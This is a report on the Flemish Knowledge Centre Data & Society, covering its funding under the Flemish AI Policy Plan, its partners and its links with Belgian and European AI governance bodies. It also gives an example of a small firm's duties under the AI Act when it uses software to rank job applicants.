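# Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society: its place in Flemish, Belgian and European AI policy

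## What the centre is and why Flanders set it up

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre for the legal, ethical and social questions that data and artificial intelligence (AI) raise. It works in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Research groups at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), KU Leuven and Ghent University run it together. The Flemish government created it in 2019 as a small part of a programme to spread AI among Flemish companies.

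Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, a job notice from 2026, names companies and policymakers as the centre's target groups and adds civil society and citizens further down. The centre writes policy recommendations for government and guidelines for companies, for instance on how to keep an AI system from systematically disadvantaging one group of the population. Departement EWI's *The three parts more in detail*, a description by the Flemish department for economy, science and innovation, lists these tasks along with regular consultations and a yearly survey of how far citizens accept and trust AI. When the centre opened, the IT magazine Computable reported that it would turn its partners' academic research into practical reports, guidelines and toolkits.

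Much of this reaches companies indirectly, by design. According to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the centre supplies umbrella organisations with current knowledge, guidelines and "teach the teacher" programmes so that they can pass the material on to their members. The centre has less than a million euros a year, so it could hardly advise Flemish firms one by one.

The centre's website now also has a timeline of when the rules of the AI Act start to apply. The AI Act is a European Union law that sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. Vleva's *Webinar 'Digitale Agenda van de EU'* (2025) dates it to 13 June 2024. The centre is about five years older, so Flanders did not set it up to help companies with this law, and the centre took on that work later.

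### Why a Belgian region has its own AI policy

Belgium is a federal state with several governments. Each decides for itself within its own field, and a federal statute does not outrank a Flemish decree. The three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels) are responsible for economic policy, including grants to companies and support for innovation. The three language communities are responsible for education and culture, and so fund the universities. The federal state keeps justice, defence, social security and most taxes. Flanders has merged its regional and community institutions into one parliament and one government, so the same government can fund AI research at a university, AI projects in a factory and AI lessons in a school.

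AI falls under all of these governments. Support for innovation is mostly a regional matter, but a large part of it is federal tax relief for research and development, which cost more than EUR 2.3 billion in lost revenue across the country in 2022, according to the Departement WEWIS (2025), the successor of the department EWI. Brussels has its own regional AI strategy for 2024 to 2029 and its own funding. The region's research funder, Innoviris (2025), gave EUR 12 million to 19 projects after a first call for AI proposals in 2016, three years before Flanders had a plan. The VUB is in Brussels, but as a Dutch-speaking university it gets its basic funding from the Flemish government.

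Therefore, no single Belgian body can direct AI policy. Coalitions such as AI4Belgium, which brings together public, private, academic and civil society organisations, can connect the governments but cannot give them instructions. Before Belgium takes a position in Europe on innovation policy, its governments must agree among themselves.

### The Flemish AI Policy Plan

The Flemish government approved its own plan on 22 March 2019, after about a year of preparation. In the spring of 2018 the consultancy PwC compared Flanders with other countries, and on 3 July some 130 people from government, the universities and business met to discuss the results. The Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), the note that sets out the plan, bases the case for spending mainly on competition. The United States and China were far ahead. A McKinsey comparison of 41 countries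 put Belgium in the group with a strong starting position, but in the middle of the field on most indicators and behind the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and Finland on many. The innovation minister, Philippe Muyters, conceded in The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* that Flanders could not match the great powers in scale or public budgets, and his answer was to specialise.

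The plan has three pillars, each with a yearly budget.

| Pillar | Who leads it | Yearly budget in the 2019 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Department EWI, with imec as coordinator | EUR 12.185 million |
| Use of AI in companies | VLAIO, the Flemish agency that funds and advises companies on innovation | EUR 15 million |
| Supporting measures | Department EWI and VLAIO | EUR 4.815 million |

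These amounts add up to EUR 32 million. The OECD policy database entry *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) rounds them to EUR 12, 15 and 5 million. The government's own note also lists a reserve of only EUR 30 million for the whole plan. The difference is in the figure for the Hermes Fund, from which VLAIO pays its grants. The note's itemised text assigns about EUR 17.4 million to the fund, while its budget table assigns EUR 15.4 million. Later accounts use the EUR 32 million total.

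The centre belongs to the third pillar, along with the Flemish AI Academy (VAIA), which coordinates AI training for researchers and professionals, and amai!, a programme that involves citizens in AI projects. About EUR 3 million of the pillar's funding went to education and training, and roughly EUR 1.1 million to public awareness. The centre's share was EUR 750,000, a little over two per cent of the plan's budget.

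In March 2024 the government renewed the plan for 2024 to 2028 and kept the three pillars. The yearly budget is now more than EUR 34 million, of which research receives EUR 14.185 million, according to *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap en Innovatie*, minister Diependaele's report on the 2024 budget. The EUR 35 million that an OECD note gives for 2024 must be the budget for the whole plan, since research alone receives well under half that amount.

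### Why a plan for business included an ethics centre

The plan's stated aim was to give an impulse to the digitalisation of Flemish companies, and to their use of AI in particular. That aim is easy to meet. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023), which consultants wrote for the department, notes that an impulse is not really a result. The government had a reason for including an ethics centre, though such a centre may look out of place in a plan for companies.

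The Vlaamse Regering wrote that new technologies bring ethical and legal problems and that people are often right to worry about them. But it found that the debate tended to get stuck on possible harms and overlook how AI could help with existing problems, above all in health care. It wanted the debate to happen earlier, at the design stage, an approach known in the literature as "ethics by design". As an example of what this should prevent, it cited an Amazon recruitment tool that produced discriminatory results. Another argument came from the EU's coordinated AI plan of December 2018, which had presented ethical, human-centred AI as what would set Europe apart.

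The government also wanted public acceptance, with Flemish people seeing new technology more as something they could help to shape and less as something that arrives from outside. Hilde Crevits, the innovation minister who opened the centre, said that ethical reflection and frameworks would widen public support for digitalisation and AI.

The centre's purpose was therefore to make the use of AI responsible, and thereby easier. The Flemish government wanted more AI in companies and funded help in using it lawfully and fairly, without intending to fund a critic. This bears on the centre's independence, though it proves little by itself. The 2019 note does not prescribe the content of the centre's advice, and the centre remains free under it to advise against a particular use.

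The make-up of the plan's governing bodies may also have influenced the order of the target groups. Governance followed a "triple helix" of government, knowledge institutions and companies, which does not include civil society. The steering group, with at most twelve members, was to represent business and research.

### The partners and the department that pays

The 2019 note uses the name "Kenniscentrum Ethiek" (knowledge centre for ethics). By the time the centre opened, its name had changed to Data & Society, and it covered law and social science on an equal footing with ethics. Its three partners, which all existed before the centre, fit the wider name. CiTiP, the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven, provides legal expertise, while imec-SMIT at the VUB and imec-MICT at Ghent University study media and digital technology from the perspective of users and society.

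The prefix in two of the names refers to imec, a large Flemish research centre for chips and digital technology with affiliated research groups at the universities. It is one of four strategic research centres that Flanders funds to bridge basic and applied research. Its Flemish grant for 2025 is EUR 157.4 million, about two hundred times that of the Knowledge Centre. Although two of its partners are affiliated with imec, the Knowledge Centre is not a branch of imec and is funded through a separate budget line.

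One of the plan's principles was to create no new legal structures, which seems to be why the centre is a partnership. It is based on the VUB campus, and the student it sought in 2026 was to apply through the VUB's job site and join a team within that university. Official lists classify the centre differently. ECOOM's *General data about Kenniscentrum Data en Maatschappij*, an entry in a Flemish register of research organisations, lists it as a "facility". The Departement WEWIS counts it in one table among thirteen specialised knowledge institutions, alongside a botanical garden and two business schools, and in another among the centres for policy-relevant research, which is closer to the task it was given in 2019.

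The department EWI funded the centre until the end of 2024. On 1 January 2025 EWI merged with the department for work and social economy to form WEWIS, which now funds the centre. WEWIS covers work, economy, science, innovation and social economy. The centre's place in the plan stayed the same, and WEWIS again relies on it for the legal and ethical side of AI.

### The mandate, and what it does not include

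The 2019 decision describes two tasks that the government would pay the centre to do. It was to follow international trends in the ethical use of AI, in sectors from biotechnology to food, and to give expert advice when policy questions or problems with AI came up in Flanders. The Departement EWI's later description is more practical and lists the centre's tools, company guidelines, consultations and survey. The mandate had grown from monitoring and advising to making things that people can use.

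The centre has no legal power. It cannot inspect a company, impose a fine, or approve or forbid an AI system, and a ministry that asks for its advice can ignore it. The OECD's entry on the centre, *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), lists it as a non-binding initiative. The AI Act has not changed this. The centre can explain the Act's duties to a company, but public authorities enforce them.

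The government monitors the centre's work through a dedicated steering group, separate from the one for the whole plan. Largely the same organisations sit on both, and van der Graaf and colleagues called the arrangement inefficient. They also found that the plan as a whole lacked concrete targets, which makes it harder to identify the results the government expects than the work it funds.

The centre's annual grant rose by less than one per cent in six years, from EUR 750,000 in the 2019 decision to EUR 756,000 in 2025, although Belgian wages follow prices automatically. Departement EWI (2023) still lists EUR 750,000. The research programme received extra money over part of that period to help cover its rising wage bill, and VAIA got ten per cent more in 2024, partly for higher staff costs, but the centre's basic grant shows no comparable increase. Unless income from other projects has filled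 the gap, the centre can probably pay for fewer hours of work than it could at the start.

It is unclear how many people the centre employs or how long its current mandate runs. The 2019 decision made the plan's funding recurrent but set no headcount or end date for the centre, and no staff figure has been found in later Flemish government documents. The centre works under a covenant, an agreement with the department. WEWIS planned to evaluate the centre in 2025 and negotiate a new covenant that autumn, but no record of the outcome has been found. The centre was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, for work that runs until the end of January 2027.

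## Working relations with Flemish research and business support

The centre wanted to hire a student in the summer of 2026 who would also work for amai!, representing both organisations at science festivals and taking notes at amai!'s citizen panels. A shared employee is good evidence of a partnership, as is money passing from one organisation to the other, or a course, tool or report that both have made. Inclusion in the same government plan is much weaker evidence, because the Flemish AI Policy Plan includes all these bodies whether or not they work together.

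### What the link with imec amounts to

Imec-SMIT and imec-MICT came to imec through iMinds, a Flemish institute for digital research that merged with imec in 2016. With this double affiliation, a social scientist can hold a university post and lead research inside imec. According to the imec-SMIT staff profile *Prof. Dr. Jo Pierson*, Pierson has belonged to the VUB group since 1996 and led its unit on data and privacy, and was also a principal investigator in an imec centre of excellence for "Humanized Technologies".

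The Knowledge Centre is less directly connected to imec than to the research group imec-SMIT. imec-SMIT's *About us* lists the centre as one of the group's three outreach programmes, alongside Mediawijs, which teaches media literacy, and Mediapunt, which shares media research. The centre's operational lead also belongs to the group's communication team, according to the imec-SMIT page *Pieter Duysburgh*, so the two clearly share staff. There is less evidence of a partnership with imec as an organisation. Imec's logo is on the centre's website, but no joint tool or report by the centre and imec's engineers has been found.

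The affiliation probably makes it easier for the centre's lawyers and sociologists to find an engineer who will explain what a system does. SMIT also has relevant experience. b2match's *IMEC-SMIT, Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, a profile on a site where research groups look for project partners, mentions work on explainable AI and on rules for managing data in complex AI systems. But imec's facilities are probably of little practical use to the centre, because explaining the AI Act to a company does not require a chip laboratory.

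The centre's ties to imec create a possible conflict of interest. Imec coordinates the plan's research pillar and benefits if the AI developed there is well received. If the government asked the centre whether one of those applications was fair, two of the centre's three groups would be judging work coordinated by imec, their own partner. Leaving the review to CiTiP, the one founding group outside imec, would help only a little, since its university, KU Leuven, also takes part in the research. For now the conflict is modest, because the centre mostly explains rules to companies and does not review Flemish research. There is no known case of the centre softening its advice for imec's sake.

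### How the research programme works

The Flanders AI Research Programme is in its second cycle, from 2024 to 2028. The University of Antwerp's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* lists eleven partners: the five Flemish universities, imec, Flanders Make (manufacturing), VIB (biotechnology), VITO (energy and environment), Sirris (technology companies) and ILVO (agriculture, fisheries and food), which joined for this cycle.

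Imec coordinates the programme, which a director leads together with research leads at the partner institutions. According to imec's job notice *Program Coordination Officer Flanders AI Research Program (Temporary assignment)*, the core staff consists of 100 doctoral students and 40 other researchers, under 90 professors. They do strategic basic research, which lies between a first idea and a test in the laboratory, and try out the results in more than 25 use cases. Companies and public organisations supply the problems. The partners work on shared lines of research, and an international expert panel judged that this had produced more than separate grants to each institution would have.

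The first cycle had four research challenges, including AI that runs locally on a device and uses little energy. The second has two. The Flanders AI Research Program's *Hasselts Leesgezelschap AI* (2023) describes them as AI-driven data science, which helps people make complex decisions, and "situated AI", which acts with people in changing surroundings. According to VUB's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)*, the two challenges share five themes: responsible, human-centred, sustainable, data-efficient and resilient AI.

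The centre is not one of the programme's eleven partners, although responsible AI is the obvious area for it to contribute. Van der Graaf and colleagues found that it works with the researchers "where needed", as VAIA does. This suggests that it gives occasional advice. Members of the three founding groups may well take part in the programme as employees of their universities, but the centre and the programme have no known shared post, budget or publication. The next chance to change this is in 2027, when the partners are to define a new cycle.

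### The evaluation of 2024

The best outside evidence on these relations is the evaluation by van der Graaf and colleagues, completed in September 2023 and published in March 2024. Departement EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022) provided for an outside consultant, panels of international experts and a self-evaluation by the coordinators of the research pillar. The department wanted a judgement on the first five years and advice for the next five. It used the same evaluation design for the Flemish cybersecurity plan, which has a similar structure.

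The department chose the consultancy Technopolis. Its evaluators called the research high in quality and often internationally leading, but were less satisfied with how the three pillars worked together. Each pillar had its own organisations, funding arrangements and goals, and the plan's designers had given too little thought to how one pillar could help another. The pillars were in contact mainly through steering groups and events, and less in their daily work. The main steering group was formally the coordinator but acted more as a sounding board, and several members were often absent. Supporting measures and research were most closely linked in VAIA's doctoral school, because some of the same people worked in both. Contact between supporting measures and business support seemed limited.

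The evaluators concentrated on the research pillar and its links with the other two, and examined supporting measures and business support less fully. The evidence for the loose tie between the centre and the researchers is therefore stronger than the evidence for the loose tie between the centre and VLAIO. The evaluation supports very few conclusions about the centre's own work. The people interviewed were positive about it, but assessing whether it had improved professionals' knowledge of AI was outside the evaluators' assignment.

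The evaluators recommended a joint identity for the whole plan and a central desk that would refer each company to the right organisation. They suggested measuring this by counting the companies referred. The central desk may be the most useful recommendation for small firms, because the available help comes from several organisations.

### Who helps companies

VLAIO has most of the funding. Departement EWI describes three kinds of support: workshops and short individual coaching, projects in which research organisations pass recent knowledge to groups of companies, and subsidies for firms that want to develop or introduce AI themselves. VLAIO reached several thousand companies in the first years, but the evaluators found that demand fell short of the budget for some schemes, including a growth subsidy for small and medium-sized firms and AI-ICON, which supports joint research by companies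 and knowledge institutions. Many Flemish companies were not yet digital enough to start with AI.

VLAIO helps lead the pillar the centre belongs to, but no shared staff or joint product has been found. In principle their roles complement each other, since VLAIO can subsidise an AI project and the centre can explain what the law requires of it. The centre's link with the AI Expertise Centre, the administration's own adviser, is better documented. Both worked with UNESCO on the project behind Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*.

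The Flanders AI European Digital Innovation Hub covers the stage between a first conversation and an investment. The EU co-finances such hubs across Europe so that companies can test a technology before they buy it. The Flemish hub had EUR 3.69 million for 2022 to 2025, of which 40 per cent, or nearly EUR 1.5 million, came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. That period has ended and no announcement of a second grant has been found, so companies may need to check whether the hub still takes requests. The Flemish hubs also offered a Digital Maturity Assessment, which the evaluators recommended for finding out whether a firm is ready for AI.

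VAIA consists of a doctoral school and a continuing education programme that the Flemish universities and colleges run together, according to UHasselt's *Flemish AI Academy 2024 (Research)*. The government expected the continuing education programme to pay for itself after three years, so VAIA has good reason to look for customers among companies. The centre's own *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar* announced two practical courses on ethical and legal questions for the autumn of 2026. VAIA's range is wider and includes introductions to AI for people without a computer science degree.

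The centre's closest partner among these bodies is amai!. Besides the shared student post, the centre helps award amai!'s new grant, the Impactbooster. amai! offers up to EUR 30,000 to AI projects that already have a Flemish subsidy and want to involve citizens, users or employees. It selects at most five projects a year. Staff of the centre and of Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science, review the applications, provided they have no other role in running the grant.

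The grant also coincides with a change in how citizens take part. Citizens used to send amai! their ideas, and researchers turned some of them into projects. In June 2026 amai! announced that it would no longer hold a separate call for ideas and would concentrate on projects already under way. Citizens can still influence the design of those projects, but only after someone else has chosen the problem. This fits poorly with the government's wish in 2019 to hold the public debate earlier.

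The Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen on 20 October 2026 is a recent example of the division of labour. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026* describes the three sessions the centre led. One was about involving employees and users, and introduced a card set for finding blind spots in the use of generative AI. Another covered the first steps under the AI Act. The third was on AI literacy (knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly), and the centre gave it jointly with VAIA, so it meets the test for a partnership. The centre's sessions dealt with law, ethics and people, and none was about subsidies or building a system. The day's programme shows how the organisations present their roles to companies, but it doesn't prove that they coordinate during the rest of the year.

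### An example: software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical packaging company in Flanders with 40 employees receives several hundred job applications a year and wants software to rank them.

The AI Act treats this as a high-risk use because Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. If the company buys a finished product, it is a "deployer" and must follow the supplier's instructions, have a competent person oversee the ranking and tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it has its own software built and uses it under its own name, it also becomes the "provider". It must then manage risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before anyone uses the system. This is a lot of work for a company of 40 people.

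These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and in August the centre published a new timeline, *brAInfood*.

| Rule | Date after the Digital Omnibus | Relevance to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI literacy among staff | Already applies, in a milder form | Yes, for everyone who works with the ranking |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | None for this software |
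| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes, the main duties |
| High-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | None for this software |

The company has gained sixteen months, but data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply. A ranking that kept putting older applicants at the bottom could be unlawful today. The literacy duty has become easier to meet, because the company must now take measures to support its staff's knowledge but no longer has to ensure a sufficient level.

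A company should probably visit the centre first, because the choice between buying and building an AI system determines its legal burden. At the Forum, the centre handed out a checklist that helps a company find out whether the AI Act applies, in which role, and what to arrange with suppliers. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* is a free tool on the AI literacy duty. The company still needs a lawyer for a contract or a dispute.

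The next question is feasibility. A small firm may hire only five people a year, far too few to train a model on past decisions or to test properly for bias. A VLAIO adviser or the innovation hub, if it is still active, could point this out before the company spends anything. The research programme is of little use at this stage because it is aimed at new methods, while the company wants a working product. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, but only with safeguards and where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company would do better to ask the supplier for test results.

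The company would go to VLAIO for funding. A subsidy seems more likely if the project builds up new knowledge in the company than if it pays for a standard licence. The company could also ask amai! for an Impactbooster and let employees and job seekers help test the ranking, but only if it already has a Flemish AI subsidy.

The services overlap most in training. VAIA, the centre and VLAIO's network all offer introductory sessions, and a personnel manager who attended all three could hear much the same explanation each time. The services also overlap somewhat in participation, since the centre has free tools for involving employees and amai! gives free support to the projects it funds.

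A company could face higher costs if it goes to VLAIO before the centre. VLAIO's advisers direct companies to schemes and partners in VLAIO's own network, and the evaluators saw little contact between that network and the centre. The company might therefore get a subsidy to build its own ranking software and learn only afterwards that this makes it a provider.

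## Links with Belgian federal bodies and European networks

The packaging company's duties come from a European law, and in Belgium a federal authority is to enforce them. Flanders funds the centre, but other governments make many of the rules it explains. With a seat on a federal or European body, the centre could learn of new rules early and comment on the drafts.

The centre's known links outside Flanders vary considerably in strength. Formal membership gives it a recognised place in another body, while a joint project involves shared work on a study, text or tool. Appearing at an event, in a directory or in an open consultation requires little more than signing up.

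Many of the federal and European links belong to the university groups behind the Knowledge Centre. According to AI4Europe's directory entry *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, CiTiP alone has more than 80 researchers. The Knowledge Centre's grant could pay for only a fraction of them, so a European project at CiTiP does not show that the Knowledge Centre took part.

| Link | Kind | Who has it |
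|---|---|---|
| Board of AI4Belgium's ethics and law working group | Formal membership | The centre |
| Work with UNESCO on AI governance in the Flemish administration | Joint project | The centre |
| Flemish-Dutch cooperation on AI | Joint project, announced only | The three groups, as partners in the centre |
| Feedback on the European Commission's White Paper on AI | Presence | The centre |
| Profile on the website of the CPDP conference | Presence | The centre, through one person |
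| Author profile on the website AIhub | Presence | The centre |
| Study of online media for the European Commission | Joint project | CiTiP and imec-SMIT |
| MediaFutures and projects under Horizon 2020 | Joint project | CiTiP |
| Entries on AI4Europe and in a Zurich centre's network list | Presence | CiTiP |
| Researcher profile at the Brussels institute FARI | Presence | Rob Heyman of imec-SMIT |

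### AI4Belgium and the charter for public services

In March 2019, the same month as the Flemish plan, the federal ministry for policy and support, BOSA, launched the AI4Belgium coalition with partners that included the technology federation Agoria. The Belgian government's national AI plan of 2022, the *Nationaal convergentieplan voor de ontwikkeling van artificiële intelligentie*, assigns the coalition's team at BOSA to run working groups and put organisations in touch with each other. The team also provides a forum for technical discussion before Belgium settles its position in international consultations.

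The centre's only documented formal membership is a seat on the board of AI4Belgium's ethics and law working group. *Towards an ethical charter for the use of AI in public administration* (2023), an announcement by FARI, the AI institute of Brussels' two main universities, lists the centre as a board member, along with FARI itself and Digital Wallonia, the Walloon digital programme. It is unclear whether the centre still holds this seat.

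On 1 March 2023 the board held a three-hour workshop in Brussels on a common AI charter for public bodies. Heyman, the centre's coordinator according to VUB's *European AI Week*, opened it with the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. The organisers wanted the same principles to apply across Belgium's governments. Suppliers working for several of them would then have one set to follow, and the ethics centres could pool their knowledge.

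The working group then drafted a charter, which BOSA put out for public consultation in March 2024. The Hoge Raad voor de Zelfstandigen en de KMO's *Advies over het ontwerp van charter voor verantwoord gebruik van artificiële intelligentie* (2024), an opinion by the federal advisory council for the self-employed and small firms, welcomed the idea of a charter but raised many objections. The consultation lasted less than four weeks, although the draft had apparently been ready since August 2023. The draft mentioned citizens but not companies. It also left open which public services it covered and whether they had to follow it.

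A later version, the Belgian government's *Charter voor verantwoord gebruik van artificiële intelligentie in overheidsdiensten* (2025 or later), addresses several of these points. It expressly covers companies and refers to the AI Act throughout. It applies when a public service uses AI to deal directly with people or to make or support an administrative decision. The council had asked whether officials could realistically disclose every use of AI for translation or for looking things up, and this narrower scope probably removes most of that problem.

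The charter has eight principles. For instance, people can deal with a staff member instead of an AI system, and services assess the risks before using a system for a new purpose. The charter guarantees human oversight only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For appeals, it refers people to existing routes such as the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court.

Two of the earlier ambitions are missing from the charter. The annex lists 40 public services, all of them federal, so the charter does not cover the Flemish administration or any municipality. The later version also omits the 2024 draft's commitment to involve citizens' representatives as far as possible whenever a service considered using AI. Public participation is one of the centre's specialities, so this omission is a loss from its point of view.

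The centre very probably contributed to the draft, since it was on the board of the group that wrote it. But neither the council's opinion nor the later charter names individual drafters, so no passage can be attributed to the centre. The charter has space for the signatures of federal digitalisation minister Vanessa Matz and the heads of three groups of public services, but it is unclear whether they have signed.

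### The federal committees and ministries

In May 2024 the federal government set up two advisory bodies. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the first, the Orientation Committee, as a body through which federal and regional authorities, universities, regulators and industry advise the government. The second, the Data and AI Ethics Advisory Committee, is independent. It is presumably the committee announced in the national plan to advise on the ethical use of AI in public services.

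No membership list was found for either committee, so it is unclear whether the centre or anyone on its staff has a seat. For the first committee, the national plan provided for twelve members, with places for ministers' representatives, BOSA, the economy ministry, the National Labour Council, several federal agencies and two universities, one of them Dutch-speaking, but none for the centre. A professor from one of the centre's groups could have taken the Dutch-speaking university seat, and Flanders could have sent someone from the centre as an observer. However, the committee the government created also includes industry, so the planned list of seats may no longer apply.

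BOSA also runs the AI observatory, which collects data on AI applications, start-ups, research and training in Belgium. The centre's survey of citizens' trust in AI would complement this data, but there is no sign that the observatory and the centre exchange data. BOSA's guidance on the ethics and law of AI, which it offers to all levels of government, also overlaps with the centre's work. A Flemish town with a question about a chatbot could therefore turn to BOSA, the centre or the AI Expertise Centre.

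The economy ministry, FPS Economy, has more influence on the rules. It coordinated Belgium's position in the AI Act negotiations and later the Act's implementation. It is also responsible for consumer protection, technical standards and the accreditation of certification bodies. The centre has no known seat or joint project there. The OECD's note on Belgium mentions the centre only as part of the Flemish plan, but the note is short and could easily have left out a committee seat.

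### Who supervises the AI Act in Belgium

The federal government has chosen the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications (BIPT), but it is uncertain whether BIPT has full legal powers yet. The AI Act requires each country to have market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems in use or on sale, and notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that carry out certain conformity assessments. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand documents about high-risk systems. Countries have a lot of freedom in how they assign these roles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, one commissioner in Cyprus has several of them, while Finland has spread the work over several existing authorities.

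Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, and Belgium was also late. That September, Euronews (2025) listed seven countries with a single point of contact for the Act, and Belgium was not one of them.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Belgium*, a law firm's guide, bases BIPT's role on the federal government agreement for 2025 to 2029. That agreement states the coalition's intentions, and BIPT still needs a law to give it powers over companies. In April 2026, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026*, a private tracker, still listed BIPT as "proposed", with FPS Economy coordinating. No later designation is known. The delay matters more for the Act's bans, some of which already apply, than for the company that ranks job applicants, whose main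 duties start only in December 2027.

BIPT, the telecommunications regulator, is a reasonable choice. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its central role in coordinating supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. That work already involves handling complaints and cooperating with other authorities. Belgium has also named 21 bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act, according to CMS.

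The centre has no part in this supervision, and no known agreement provides for it to advise BIPT or answer questions on BIPT's behalf. A company that follows the centre's explanation of the Act has no guarantee that BIPT will read the Act the same way.

### The agreement with the Netherlands

Between October 2019 and September 2021, when Hilde Crevits was Flemish minister for the economy and Mona Keijzer was Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, the Flemish and Dutch governments agreed to cooperate on AI. Computable reported that the agreement covered data sharing, good governance and the ethics of AI. Crevits and Keijzer also discussed how to involve citizens and civil society in AI applications.

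The agreement refers to the centre indirectly. Computable lists "the Flemish research groups that work together" in the centre among the parties that could coordinate more of their activities. The Dutch parties were the Netherlands AI Coalition and the ELSA Labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. Crevits and Keijzer promised to ensure this coordination, but Computable mentions no budget, deadline or specific project.

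It is unclear what the agreement led to. The partners suited each other, and researchers in Brussels and the Netherlands can work together without ministerial approval, so even a joint study would not necessarily have resulted from it. For now, the agreement is evidence that two governments saw the centre's groups as natural partners for the Dutch, but it is not evidence of a working partnership.

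### Conferences, EU projects and networks

CPDP (Computers, Privacy and Data Protection) is a large annual conference in Brussels. *Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij*, a profile page on the conference site, lists the centre as Sultan Erdogan's institution. It gives no year or role, so Erdogan may have spoken, chaired a session or helped to organise one. The page ends with a stray request to check whether the attached logo is the right one, so the text was probably pasted from an email. A logo would suit a partner or session organiser better than an individual speaker, but this is weak evidence for calling the centre a partner of CPDP.

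The same profile describes the centre as contributing to legal frameworks and guidelines, without naming any. One documented European contribution is its feedback on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, an early step towards the AI Act. According to AIhub's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020), the centre observed that the Commission had more concrete plans for excellence in AI than for trust in it, and asked for an equally practical roadmap for ethics, social welfare and law. It also wanted more attention for employees whose work AI would change, and enough expertise among regulatory officials. The Commission's consultation was open to everyone, so taking part gave the centre no special position.

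The university groups are much more active in Europe. European Sources Online's *KU Leuven* lists a 2022 study of media plurality and diversity online that CiTiP and the VUB's media researchers carried out for the European Commission with institutes in Amsterdam and Florence. *KU Leuven Centre*, from the European project MediaFutures, describes how CiTiP gave start-ups and artists workshops and guidance on legal questions. The Knowledge Centre does similar work for Flemish companies and may well find this experience useful. researchportal.be's *Marie-Christine Janssens*, the profile of a CiTiP member, includes projects on publishing and on sharing mobility data, funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme.

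The centre itself is not known to have been a partner in any EU-funded project. This may be because EU research grants normally go to legal entities, and the Flemish plan ruled out new legal structures. If the centre's staff did take part in a European project, the contract would probably name the VUB, KU Leuven or Ghent University. The centre's absence from lists of grants is therefore weak evidence that its staff do no European work.

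The Knowledge Centre has no documented formal membership in a European or international network of AI ethics or internet policy centres. The obvious candidate is the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, but it is unclear whether the centre belongs to it. That network dates from 2012 and, according to HIIG's *Global network for internet research*, organises joint research and events. ITSL, a Zurich centre for technology and law, lists CiTiP alongside Harvard's Berkman Center in its *Network*, but CiTiP's listing does not amount to membership for the Knowledge Centre.

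## How far the centre shapes AI governance, compared with similar bodies

The centre has chances to influence AI governance through the boards, projects and conferences it takes part in. Showing that it has had any influence requires a different kind of evidence. This section distinguishes three grades of influence.

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People who write rules or policy ask the centre for input | An invitation, a commissioned study or a place in a project |
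| Uptake | They adopt that input in a text | A citation, or a passage that matches the centre's proposal and was missing from earlier drafts |
| Effect | An organisation changes what it does | A new procedure, an altered or withdrawn AI system, a person with a new responsibility |

Access is fairly easy to document, but the other two are hard. Texts on AI ethics often resemble each other because they draw on the same European guidelines, so a similar passage proves little. A missing citation doesn't prove much either, since an official can take advice over the phone and never record it.

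### A governance vision for the Flemish administration

The centre's best-documented access to government is a project with UNESCO to prepare the Flemish administration for AI. The EU funds it through the Technical Support Instrument, which pays for expertise when member states' governments want to carry out reforms. *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, dates the project to 2024–2026 and lists Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish digital agency, as the responsible organisation. The project includes an assessment of the administration's readiness, work on IT infrastructure and cybersecurity, and training for officials.

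The centre worked on one part, a common vision of how the administration should govern its own use of AI. Its partners were UNESCO's AI ethics team and the AI Expertise Centre, the unit of Digitaal Vlaanderen that helps Flemish and local administrations with AI. They interviewed experts and held three interactive workshops. On 23 October 2026 Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij published the result in six points:

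1. Give your principles a backbone.
2. Build locally on a shared foundation.
3. Give AI governance the right weight at the right moment.
4. Treat governance as a lasting task.
5. With (great) AI comes (great) responsibility.
6. Keep humanity in the loop.

The first point concerns the administration's existing AI principles. The centre calls them good but asks which rules staff must follow, who checks that they do, and what happens if they don't. It wants guidelines, procedures, clear responsibilities and monitoring. For instance, a principle of human oversight is of little use to an employment adviser until someone has decided when the adviser may overrule the software.

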